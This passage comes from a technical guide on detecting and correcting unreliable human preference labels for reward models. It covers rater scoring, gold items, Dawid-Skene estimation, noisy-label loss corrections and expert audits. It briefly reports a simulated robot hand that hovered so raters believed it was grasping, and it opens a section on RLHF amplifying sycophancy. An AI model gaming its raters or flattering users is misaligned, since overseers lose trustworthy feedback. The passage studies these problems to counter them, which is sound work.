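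### Deciding when an item is finished

The running probability can also be used to decide when to stop collecting votes on an image, so that volunteers can spend most of their time on doubtful cases. Space Warps removed an image from the website once its probability of containing a lens fell below one in ten million. *Survey of gravitationally lensed objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI)* (Sonnenfeld, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes a later search that stopped showing an image once it had at least four votes and a probability below one in 100,000, or once it had 30 votes, whatever the probability. In earlier searches, an image without a lens had typically needed about four votes, and an image with a lens about eleven.

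A preference pair starts at even odds, so it needs fewer votes. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. If the developer stops as soon as one response leads by three votes, the leading response is the better one 98% of the time. This takes about 4.8 votes per pair on average. Asking exactly five people about every pair takes slightly more votes, and the majority is right only 94% of the time.

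Some items remain disputed however many people vote on them. *Radio Galaxy Zoo Data Release 1* (Wong, Garon et al., 2024) describes a project in which volunteers matched sources of radio waves to their galaxies. The team first collected 20 votes on every image, then found that five were enough for the simplest ones. When the first volunteers disagreed about an image, more votes generally did not resolve the disagreement. A feedback programme should therefore cap the number of votes and send items that are still disputed to an expert, or to the checks that separate mistakes from differences of taste.

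Experts can then spend their time on a small part of the data. Sonnenfeld and colleagues began with 288,109 images, of which 1,577 had at least an even chance of containing a lens, based on the volunteers' votes. The researchers inspected all 1,577 and judged about half to be possible lenses or better. As with red-teamers' reports, an auditor also needs a random sample of the items the crowd rejected.

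### How many gold items a rater needs

A score on a few gold items is very uncertain. If a rater gets a share $a$ of $n$ gold items right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to a rater who scores 80%. The last column is for gold items split equally between those where A is better and those where B is better, because the confusion matrix needs a separate accuracy for each kind.

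| Gold items | Margin for overall accuracy | Margin for each row of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | ±25 points |
| 50 | ±11 points | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±11 points |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±6 points |

Twenty gold items are enough to identify a rater who is guessing but too few to rank competent raters. If a developer dismissed anyone who got fewer than 14 right, about 9% of raters whose true accuracy is 80% would be dismissed by bad luck, and 25% of those whose true accuracy is 60% would stay. Each rater must judge about 140 gold items before a gap between 80% and 70% exceeds the margin of error.

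Citizen-science projects often have less evidence than this. Space Warps volunteers saw an average of 29 images with known answers in the first round. Radio Galaxy Zoo compared registered volunteers with experts on 20 gold items and gave each volunteer between zero and five votes, depending on how well they matched. Anyone who had judged fewer than five gold items got one vote. Weighting raised typical agreement on two-part sources from 0.63 to 0.69, but this doesn't show that the answers became more accurate, because giving extra votes to people who think alike also raises agreement.

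Small samples can also produce unwarranted certainty. A rater who has correctly judged three gold items where A was better and three where B was better has a measured accuracy of 100%. Under Bayes' rule, that rater's next vote would settle the item regardless of any later votes. Space Warps avoided this with add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each count. Three out of three becomes four out of five, or 80%, and a rater with no record starts at 50%. The software also repeated its calculations with a range of plausible accuracies to show how uncertain each image's probability was.

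### Choosing the gold items

A set of gold items also has to cover every answer a rater might give. In the Active Asteroids project, volunteers looked for comet-like tails on asteroids, and every training image showed one. Chandler, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Active Asteroids Citizen Science Program* that a volunteer who always answered "yes" would therefore get a perfect score. About 35% of volunteers reported tails in more than a fifth of their images, though the team expected tails in no more than about 1% of images.

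The team combined the training score with two others, one for experience and one that fell as a volunteer said "yes" more often. This reduced the number of images that the scientists had to inspect from 2,513 to 1,718, rather than the 1,807 that the training score alone would have left, and kept every image on a list of strong candidates. A similar bias can go undetected in preference data. If the better response is also the longer one in every gold pair, a rater who always chooses the longer response gets a perfect score. The gold set should therefore include pairs in which the shorter, plainer or less agreeable response is right, and the correct answer should appear equally often on each side of the screen.

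Raters' accuracy can also change over time, so a test on the first day is not enough. The scores of Active Asteroids volunteers usually rose with experience, but not always. Sonnenfeld and colleagues used known images to teach volunteers and keep them alert as well as to measure them. When a developer uses known items to give raters instant feedback, a wrong gold answer does extra harm because it teaches every rater the same mistake. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers exposed ten errors in a professional catalogue, which is a reason to recheck any gold item that good raters keep "failing".

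### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Some projects have too few gold items, or none. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for this situation in 1979. It estimates the raters' confusion matrices and the true answers at the same time, using only the answers that different raters gave to the same items.

This is possible because agreement rates contain information about accuracy. Suppose three raters make independent mistakes, and each is equally accurate whichever response is better. Two raters with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

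$$a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Say the first and second raters agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% produce exactly these figures. The only other solution is 10%, 20% and 40%, in which all three raters are usually wrong.

With more raters and fuller matrices, the developer finds the answer by repetition. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the method to preference data. The procedure can start from the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the truth. The next step is to work out each rater's confusion matrix as if those guesses were correct, and then use the matrices to make better guesses. The two steps alternate until the results stop changing:

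$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}} \qquad\qquad \gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

Here $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the chance that rater $j$ answers $k$ when the truth is $t$, and the first formula calculates it from the items that rater $j$ judged. The square bracket equals 1 when rater $j$'s answer to item $i$, written $y_{ij}$, is $k$, and 0 otherwise. The second formula uses Bayes' rule again to give $\gamma_{it}$, the probability that the true answer to item $i$ is $t$, multiplying over everyone who judged that item. The overall frequency of each true answer is $\pi_t$, which the procedure also re-estimates in every round. Statisticians call this alternation expectation-maximisation.

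Space Warps tried a similar calculation on all its votes at once. In the first round, this did about as well as updating after each vote. In the second, it seemed slightly better, but that round had only 152 simulated lenses, too few to be sure.

The method works only under strict conditions. Every item must have one true answer, which rules out items where raters differ in taste. Each rater's matrix must be the same for every item, easy or hard. Among items with the same true answer, one rater's mistake must not make another's more likely. And most raters must be right more often than wrong, or the calculation may return the wrong one of the two solutions above.

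Shared mistakes break these conditions. Suppose a tenth of the pairs contain a confident falsehood that fools most people. Ordinary raters are right on 85% of normal pairs but only 20% of the misleading ones, or 78.5% overall. One expert is right on 95% of both. The consensus of a large group of ordinary raters will be right on almost every normal pair and wrong on almost every misleading one. Judged against that consensus, the ordinary raters appear to be 84.5% accurate and the expert 86%. The gap between them shrinks from 16.5 points to 1.5, and the expert's score drops because catching a falsehood counts as an error.

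Gold items that include misleading pairs restore the gap, but a single matrix per rater still gives the wrong answer on those pairs. Suppose the expert correctly chooses A on one of them and three ordinary raters choose B. If Bayes' rule is applied with the raters' overall accuracies, A has a 28% chance of being correct. With accuracies measured only on misleading pairs, the three votes for B become evidence for A, and the chance that A is correct rises above 99%. A developer who suspects a particular kind of mistake should score raters separately on items of that kind, with enough gold items for each.

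### Blind spots that a whole crowd shares

Sonnenfeld and colleagues' search is an example of where rater scoring fails. They made about 12,000 simulated lenses and used a formula to class them as easy or hard, based on how visible the bent light was. The volunteers' votes gave 90% of the easy lenses a probability above 0.5, but only a third of the hard ones.

Some of the hard lenses were impossible to see in the images. The software still gave almost every image in the search a final probability close to zero or one, because the method applies the same two accuracy figures to all of a volunteer's votes, whether the image is easy or hard. Several votes of "no lens" therefore count as strong evidence of absence even when nobody could have seen a lens.

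Stopping early makes this worse. If a false claim has a 70% chance of misleading each rater, the rule that stops collecting votes on a pair at a three-vote lead will choose the wrong response 93% of the time. A developer who assumes these raters are 80% accurate will record each of those errors with 98% confidence.

Volunteers in the Andromeda Project gave low scores to star clusters near the bright centre of the Andromeda galaxy, where clusters look compact and smooth, with few separate stars. The astronomers added 35 clusters from that region by hand, most of which earlier surveys had already confirmed. Volunteers also tended to mark doubtful background galaxies as clusters, possibly because the website's marking tool was set to "cluster" by default. The astronomers therefore counted an object as a galaxy if at least 30% of the people who marked it said it was one, rather than requiring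 a majority. They found both biases by comparing the volunteers' answers with an outside source, and they corrected each one for a whole class of objects without changing any individual volunteer's weight.

Low agreement does not always mean low accuracy. In one part of Radio Galaxy Zoo, volunteers' typical agreement on simple, isolated sources was only 0.63. Two of the scientists checked a sample from that part of the project and agreed with the volunteers' verdicts at least 90% of the time, even where the volunteers had been divided.

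Gold items can also distort results, because weighting tends to produce results that resemble the calibration data, as Johnson and colleagues observe. They had more than 3,000 simulated clusters with known answers but did not base the weights on them, because they had deliberately made the simulations close to the limit of what people could see. Instead, they gave more weight to volunteers who agreed with others, which avoids that distortion but strengthens the majority's bias.

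The risk is greater for AI feedback. An astronomer can simulate a lens because physics determines what it looks like, and a developer can plant a false date in a history answer, but nobody can create a gold answer to which of two condolence letters is kinder. If a developer writes one anyway, raters who share the developer's taste will gain weight, and the reward model will learn that taste as if it were quality. Weights from factual gold items should apply only to factual questions, because being good at spotting wrong dates doesn't make someone a better judge of kindness.

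### Rater scoring on preference data

Huang and colleagues tested the Dawid-Skene method on the helpfulness ratings in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two collections whose disagreements Zhang and colleagues had sorted by cause. For each rater, they estimated a matrix covering three possible answers (A, B or a tie) and averaged the rater's accuracy over the three to get a reliability score. In MultiPref, the average score was 0.65, and most of the very low scores belonged to people who had labelled only a few pairs, so the small-sample problem applies here too.

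They then trained small models directly on the pairs, giving more weight to those where reliable raters agreed. With the Llama 3 model and direct preference optimisation, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Across two datasets, two models and three training methods, the Arena-Hard result improved in ten of twelve comparisons and fell slightly in the other two. Four of the improvements were statistically significant.

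It is less clear why the method helped. It classed 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, compared with 12% of each under a simple vote. Training leaves ties out, so part of the gain may come from discarding contested pairs. HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the labels listed first as one person's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. They argue that these positions still differ systematically, but a method that improves results without identifying individual raters may not work mainly by finding the good ones.

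Their comparisons rule out the simplest version of this explanation. Dropping the pairs on which raters said they were least confident raised the Arena-Hard result only to 45.2%. Keeping the extra weight for agreement but using simple votes for the labels gave 42.5%, below ordinary training. A fairer test would discard the same number of pairs by vote count alone. Even if the method clearly beat that alternative, the result would not show that the new labels were correct, because the benchmarks measure which answers an automatic judge prefers, and the judge may make the same mistakes as the raters.

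Users are harder to score than paid raters, because a developer can't easily insert gold items into their conversations. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing a user responses from two models, or from two versions of one model. They use the difference between the models to infer how reliable each user's choices are, again by expectation-maximisation, and filter out the less reliable labels. They report that this improved the trained model. If favouring the stronger model raises a user's reliability score, though, the method could penalise someone whose tasks suit the weaker one.

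A third approach scores raters by consistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes measuring how stable a rater's answers are over time, across wordings and across screen positions, then combining these measures into one reliability score, using either their weighted average or the lowest of the three. A developer would then multiply the training loss for each rater's labels by that rater's score. This method doesn't require items with known answers, but it gives full weight to a rater who consistently holds a false belief. If the score used raw repeat rates, it would also give half weight to a rater who guesses, while Bayes' rule would give them none. A developer can correct for guessing by subtracting the agreement expected from chance, but only items with known answers can reveal the false belief.

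A team can test any of these methods by holding out some gold items when calculating the weights, combining the raters' votes on those items with and without weighting, and comparing the error rates separately for each kind of item. If weighting reduces errors on the easy items but not on the misleading ones, the money for more labels is better spent on having experts label the misleading items.

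## Correcting labels and training on noisy ones

Developers often find mistakes only after the raters have moved on, or in a public dataset whose raters nobody can identify. They can still collect new labels for doubtful pairs, drop those pairs, give them less weight, flip their labels, or leave the data alone and change the loss. Any of these can reduce the harm from random mistakes, but they can fail or make matters worse when raters share the same mistakes, unless the developer also has some trusted labels.

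| Option | What it assumes | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | The new judge knows more than the original rater | Experts who see neither label often reject the new one |
| Drop | The remaining pairs still cover every kind of item | The model gets worse on the kinds of item that lost the most pairs |
| Down-weight | Doubtful labels are wrong more often than others | Experts find the doubtful labels no worse than the rest |
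| Flip | More than half of the doubtful labels are wrong | Experts side with the original label at least half the time |
| Change the loss | The developer knows the flip rate, and it is the same for every pair | Scores become extreme on easy pairs, and misleading pairs stay reversed |

Relabelling usually costs the most, but it may be worth it. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small language models and people short of time to simulate unreliable example answers and comparisons. They found that refining the labels mattered more than preference optimisation.

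### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Changing the loss is the cheapest option, because nobody has to look at the data again. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed how to train on randomly flipped labels and get, on average, the same result as with clean ones. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, the corrected loss is

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\text{given label}) - e\,\ell(\text{opposite label})}{1-2e}$$

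If the reward model scores response A one point above response B and the flip rate is 20%, the correction changes the loss from 0.31 to −0.02 when the label favours A, and from 1.31 to 1.65 when it favours B. If A really is better, 80% of labels will favour A and 20% will favour B, so the average corrected loss is 0.31, the same as the uncorrected loss for a correct label.

The correction increases every label's effect on the scores without identifying which labels are wrong. Over many pairs, the extra effect of the correct labels cancels the effect of the wrong ones.

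In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) applied the formula to direct preference optimisation and noted that it also works for reward models. They proved that flips still make the trained policy less accurate, by a factor of up to about $1/(1-2e)$. The correction removes the bias but does not restore the lost information, so the developer still needs extra labels. In tests on film reviews and Anthropic's preference data, it withstood noise better than ordinary training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still includes the correction and suggests setting $e$ between 0.05 and 0.2.

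Label smoothing, an older technique that Wang and colleagues used on reward models, looks almost the same as the correction but has the opposite effect on scores. It adds the loss on the opposite label, whereas the correction subtracts it. If random flips of 20% of the labels have reduced an 80% preference to 68%, the corrected loss brings the model's prediction back to 80%, but smoothing at the same rate lowers it to 61%. Smoothing can stop a model from memorising individual wrong labels, but it further shrinks score gaps that random mistakes have already reduced.

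The correction also depends on a good estimate of the flip rate $e$. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, a true 80% preference is estimated as 90%, and the score gap grows from 1.39 to 2.20. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, which means training with several values and comparing the results on held-out data. This can work for random mistakes, but if the same raters labelled the held-out data, it contains their shared mistakes too.

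### When the flip rate varies between items

Suppose that raters make no mistakes on two-thirds of the pairs but choose the wrong response 60% of the time on the rest, perhaps because of a confident falsehood. The overall flip rate is 20%. A developer who measures it correctly and applies the correction to every pair changes an observed preference $p'$ into

$$p = \frac{p' - e}{1-2e}$$

On the misleading pairs, only 40% of labels favour the right answer. The correction lowers this to $(0.40-0.20)/0.60$, or 33%, which makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. On the other pairs, the correction raises 100% to 133%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so training keeps widening the score gap until something else stops it.

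The formula works with separate rates. A flip rate of 60% on the misleading pairs gives $(0.40-0.60)/(1-1.20)$, which is 100%. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof covers only flip rates below 50%, but the arithmetic also holds above that, where it amounts to reversing the labels. However, it is hard to discover that these pairs have a 60% flip rate, because their labels look just like those of pairs where 60% of careful raters really prefer the other response.

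### Finding suspect labels with confident learning

The other options require a developer to decide which labels to doubt. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) introduced a widely used method in *Confident Learning* and released it as a free program, Cleanlab. The developer trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict labels for the rest, then repeats this with different parts until every item has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its label.

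The program then sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability the model gives that label on items that carry it. Suppose the average is 0.80 for items labelled "harmful". If a response labelled "harmless" has a predicted probability of 0.85 of being harmful, the program flags it as a likely error. At 0.75, the program does not flag it, even though the model still gives "harmful" the higher probability. Separate thresholds prevent the program from flagging too many items when the model is overconfident about one label.

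Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds label errors exactly under certain conditions. It also outperformed seven other methods on a standard set of small photographs. They assume class-conditional noise, in which every photograph of a leopard is equally likely to be mislabelled "jaguar". This assumption fails when raters make the same mistakes about confident or flattering responses, because those responses are then more likely to be mislabelled than others.

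Even for photographs, the flagged items may not be the ones people recognise as errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the two did not match well on a standard collection of images that many people had relabelled.

### Asking several reward models

In early 2024, Wang and colleagues used reward models to look for mislabeled pairs. They trained ten models on Anthropic's data, each in a different order, and averaged the gaps between the models' scores for the two responses in each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average score was higher for the response the rater had rejected, even though every model had been trained on the rater's choice.

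They then had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. It agreed with the original label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the most negative average gap, 54% of pairs with an average gap near zero, and 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gap. A reward model trained only on the tenth of the training data with the most negative gaps did worse than guessing on the validation set, but training on the same pairs with their labels flipped produced a useful model. This shows that those labels conflict with the general pattern in the data from the same crowd of raters.

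Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, tried to avoid this dependence by using outside models. They chose eight reward models that had done well on RewardBench, a public test, counted how many agreed with each label in Anthropic's data, and used the count to decide what to do with the labeled pair.

| Models that agree with the label | Share of pairs | Treatment |
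|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | Flip |
| One to three | 18.7% | Drop pairs about harmlessness and keep the rest |
| Four to seven | 37.2% | Keep |
| All eight | 37.1% | Keep |

They based these rules on a human check. Three annotators relabelled 40 pairs from each group and could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". In one pair where no model agreed with the original rater, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater had preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys.

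Yeh and colleagues examined the cases where most of their annotators also disagreed with the original label, and classed only 64% as clear mistakes. The rest involved taste, different standards, or two bad responses. Flipping every label in this group therefore corrects many errors, but it also marks one response as better in some pairs where neither is. The researchers dropped many of the harmlessness pairs because annotators often found both responses bad, and the original raters must therefore have chosen more or less arbitrarily.

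A small Llama 3 model trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 prompts, according to GPT-4o, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The method did better than ten alternatives, including a single reward model, GPT-4o's own judgments, and Wang and colleagues' approach of training reward models on the same data.

Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. But they seem to have tested each model on its own version of the data. Removing or flipping labels that conflict with reward models' scores makes the remaining labels easier for another model to predict, even if the changes were wrong.

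### Dropping close pairs

A developer can also drop pairs whose responses are close in quality, without deciding whether their labels are wrong. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating a preference between 30% and 70% to within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the confidence required. Few projects can afford that many labels. The researchers instead train a first reward model, drop pairs whose responses have similar scores, and train again. They report better reward models and policies.

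To check the idea, they asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original labels less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the smallest score differences, and 83% of the time on the 20% with the largest.

Their filter uses only the size of the difference, not its direction. It would keep the pair in which a rater preferred "That's a tough one" to sensible study advice, because the reward models scored the two responses very differently. The filter can also discard useful information, since Wu's experiments with swapped labels suggested that much of what a reward model learns comes from close pairs.

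The effect of dropping pairs can vary widely between datasets. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested a filter that kept only pairs whose responses received sufficiently different scores from a first model. An AI judge then compared the trained policy with its starting version. Filtering raised the trained policy's win rate from 57.7% to 62.6% on summaries but lowered it from 59.9% to 55.1% on Anthropic's dialogues.

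### Limiting the pull of a single label

Bukharin and colleagues' own method keeps every pair but adds a correction, $\delta_i$, to the score gap for pair $i$. The predicted probability of the rater's choice becomes

$$P = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} + \delta_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A large $\delta_i$ lets the formula explain a strange label as a mistake, so the scores do not have to change as much to fit it. To prevent the method from explaining away every label, the loss adds a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$. The best correction for given scores is then

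$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - (r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),\; 0\right\}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the correction is zero whenever the reward model agrees with the label. For the study-advice pair, where Wang and colleagues' reward models disagreed with the label by 5.86 points, the correction would be 5.86. The formula would then treat the label as equally likely to be right or wrong, and the label would affect the scores about half as strongly as in ordinary training. Larger values of $\lambda$ allow fewer corrections.

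The method raised the win rate to 64.1% on dialogues and 62.1% on summaries. It corrected 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. These shares depend on $\lambda$, which the researchers tuned for performance, so they do not measure the error rate.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the method can recover the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A steady error rate breaks this condition, because doubling the data then doubles the number of wrong labels.

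They also tested the method on simulated robots with simulated raters. Raters of one kind all gave too much weight to the end of each clip. When this bias was strongest, a running robot trained in the ordinary way earned 69% of the reward it could earn with perfect feedback, compared with 79% using the corrections. Raters of another kind reversed the labels on the clearest pairs. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the robot earned 9% with ordinary training and 21% with the corrections. The method helped in both cases, but it did not make up for a large group of errors on important pairs.

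### Leaving out labels that do not fit

In May 2026, Pan and colleagues proposed a method that compares each label with the labels on similar responses. It uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics originally concerned with the cheapest way to move goods from one set of places to another. Here the "goods" are labelled responses, and the method has to match them with the reward model's predictions. Matching labelled response $i$ with the prediction for response $j$ costs

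$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

The first term measures how different the two responses are in meaning, using numerical representations $z$ from a language model. The second measures how far label $r_i$ is from the prediction $\hat r_j$. The total is small for a label that resembles the predictions for similar responses and large for one that contradicts them. The method matches only a fraction $\kappa$ of the data, leaving out the part with the largest totals. It then trains the reward model on the matches, recalculates the totals, and repeats.

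The researchers flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and tested the reward models on unchanged labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses, the average squared error was 0.089 with ordinary training, 0.062 with the best rival method and 0.057 with their method. Their method was also clearly better than ordinary training and slightly better than the best rival on the other two datasets.

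They also trained policies using reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Another language model judged how often the policies responded safely to attempts to get past their safety rules. On HarmBench, a standard test, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for a Qwen model and from 0.953 to 0.965 for a Llama model.

The tests leave out the hardest case, in which the wrong labels follow a consistent pattern. Pan and colleagues argue that mistakes in preference data depend on the item, but they describe the flips they added by only two rates, one for positive labels and one for negative. The flips therefore seem to have been made regardless of what the responses said, which is the easiest pattern for a method that relies on similar responses. They acknowledge that the method could fail if wrong labels imitate a consistent pattern, and give deliberate attacks as the example. Sincere raters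 who all reward dead web links would cause the same problem.

### Do noise estimates measure error?

To set $\kappa$, Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab to estimate the share of wrong labels and left out that fraction of the data. They published Cleanlab's estimates for five datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
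| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | People | 39.0% |
| SHP, from votes on Reddit | People | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues present these figures as evidence of widespread noise, but they do not describe any human check of the flagged labels. A flag shows only that a label conflicted with a model's prediction.

The form of the data may explain much of the difference. In the three datasets with low figures, each response has its own score, while the other two consist of comparisons. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples in Anthropic's data, about twice the 160,000 pairs that Lin and colleagues count, so Pan's team probably treated each response as a separate item labelled "chosen" or "rejected". Even if both responses in a pair are excellent, one must be labelled "rejected". A model that sees only that response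 will predict "chosen", and the program may flag a correct label.

A model that has learned nothing would also produce a high estimate. If its predictions are unrelated to the labels, the average probability of "chosen" is about the same for chosen and rejected responses. Roughly half of the rejected responses then score above that average by chance, and the program flags them. It also flags about half of the chosen ones. SHP's 47.8% is close to what a model that cannot predict the labels would produce, so it is weak evidence of how many labels are wrong.

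A low figure doesn't prove that a dataset is accurate either, because the software can miss shared mistakes. Pan and colleagues still considered the three datasets with low figures reliable enough to use as ground truth in their experiments.

Estimates for Anthropic's data vary about thirtyfold between methods, although the studies used different parts and versions of it.

| What the method counts | Share of Anthropic's labels |
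|---|---|
| Labels that receive a correction (Bukharin and colleagues) | 1.2% |
| Labels that differ from those on similar pairs (Zhu and colleagues) | 5.4% |
| Labels that all eight outside reward models reject (Yeh and colleagues) | 7.1% |
| Labels that ten models trained on the data reject on average (Wang and colleagues) | about 25% |
| Labels that at least five of eight outside models reject (Yeh and colleagues) | 25.8% |
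| Labels that Cleanlab flags (Pan and colleagues) | 39.0% |

A developer who deleted every label that Cleanlab flagged would lose more than 30 times as many labels as Bukharin and colleagues corrected. None of these figures measures how many labels are wrong.

### Cleaning human labels with models of human labels

All of these detectors learned from labels, and many of those labels came from people. If those people shared a mistake, the detector will treat the mistaken labels as correct. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which one answer is a confident falsehood, and raters preferred the falsehood in 700 of them. A reward model trained on this data learns to prefer the falsehood, so it flags the 300 correct labels as errors and accepts the 700 wrong ones. Dropping the flagged labels leaves 700 pairs, all labeled wrong, and flipping them makes all 1,000 labels wrong.

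The usual measurements would show this as an improvement. The labels now agree with one another, so a new reward model predicts them more accurately. An AI judge that prefers confident answers may also prefer the new policy.

Outside reward models reduce the risk, because they are less likely to have learned the peculiarities of one crowd, but they do not remove it. Raters in different projects can fall for the same confident tone, and some reward models learned from AI judgments that favour length or style. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that even high-scoring reward models may not match people's true preferences. Agreement among eight reward models is also weaker evidence if they learned from overlapping data, just as raters with correlated mistakes provide less evidence than the same number of independent raters.

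### Checking a small sample with experts

Trusted labels avoid this circularity, and a developer needs them for only a small part of the data. Experts should relabel a random sample of the examples that the software flagged and another of those it accepted. They should not see the original labels or know which examples were flagged, since people often adopt an AI's mistaken answer.

Suppose the software flags 1,000 of 10,000 pairs. Experts check 200 flagged pairs and find 120 wrong labels, or 60%. They also check 200 unflagged pairs and find 20 wrong labels, or 10%. That implies about 600 wrong labels among the flagged pairs and 900 among the unflagged ones, so the software missed more mistakes than it found. The overall error rate is about 15%.

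The developer can now compare the options for the flagged pairs.

| Treatment of the flagged pairs | Wrong labels remaining | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 1,500 of 10,000 | 15% |
| Flip all of them | 1,300 of 10,000 | 13% |
| Drop all of them | 900 of 9,000 | 10% |
| Have experts relabel all of them | 900 of 10,000 | 9% |

Flipping helps least because it turns the 400 correct labels into new mistakes. If the experts had found that 95% of the flagged labels were wrong, flipping would have been almost as good as relabelling and much cheaper. With 20 errors in a sample of 200, the true number of missed mistakes could be anywhere from about 500 to 1,300.

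The developer should also calculate these rates for each kind of item. For most kinds, flagged labels should be wrong more often than accepted ones. If the experts find the opposite on questions about drug doses, the software has probably learned the raters' mistake, and the developer should not let it change any labels on those questions. The sample also gives the flip rate for each kind of item, which the corrected loss uses. But when that rate is close to 50%, the correction divides by a number near zero and becomes unstable, so new expert labels are safer.

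The developer should keep some of the expert-checked pairs out of the cleaning process and use them to compare models trained with each option. The original raters can also help if they are still available. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking raters to recheck a label when every reward model disagrees with it, and assigning more raters to pairs on which the models disagree with each other. This would catch slips like the one about the dog, but a rater who believes a falsehood will usually confirm the mistaken label.

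### Adjusting for what a rater knows

Another approach keeps the original labels but weights each one by how much the rater is likely to know about that item. A nurse's choice between two answers about wound care should count for more than the same nurse's choice between two answers about tax law. A single reliability score for each rater, as in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), cannot make that distinction.

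One version adds a slope, $\beta$, to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses this slope to represent a rater's ability. A rater with a slope of zero guesses, and as the slope grows, the rater's choices approach perfect accuracy. Suppose A is two points better than B. A pharmacist with a slope of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, and a layperson with a slope of 0.2 chooses it 60% of the time. A model given both slopes can infer the same two-point gap from either group's labels, although it needs far more labels from laypeople to estimate the gap as precisely.

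*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version in which the slope can be negative, for a source that tends to choose the worse response, and an older alternative in which a rater has the same chance of reporting the wrong preference however large the gap is. A positive slope suits a rater who cannot see fine differences, because most of the errors fall on close pairs, while a fixed chance of error suits a rater who sometimes presses the wrong button.

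Neither version solves the problem of shared mistakes by itself. If the slope and the score gap both change sign, the predicted probability stays the same. When 69% of raters choose B, the formula fits equally well whether B is better and the raters are competent or A is better and B has misled them. The developer has to use trusted items, or other knowledge of what the raters could have known, to decide which is true.

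*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* builds an estimate of what raters know into training by adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match what the rater values. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. The adjustment can only be as good as the developer's estimate. A developer who wrongly assumed that nurses knew little about wound care, for example, would discount good labels.

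*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* extends the idea from what raters know to what they believe the AI has done. The people who rewarded OpenAI's simulated robot hand for hovering in front of an object believed it was about to grasp the object. A developer who models this belief can infer that they wanted a grasp, rather than taking their choices literally and concluding that they wanted the hand to hover. The paper also examines when feedback remains ambiguous because several combinations of beliefs and values would explain it. In a case like the robot hand, a developer could resolve the ambiguity by asking raters an additional question, such as whether the hand is touching the object.

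## Testing a reward model for shared mistakes

Even after cleaning the labels, a developer does not know which mistakes the reward model has learned. But a reward model can score any response, so the developer can write responses to test for a suspected mistake. The best time to do this is before training the policy, because a policy can learn to give a wrong answer regularly even if the reward model only slightly prefers it.

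### How a small preference becomes a habit

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain why models often flatter users more after training on human preferences. Under the usual training objective, with its penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy gives each response $y$ the probability

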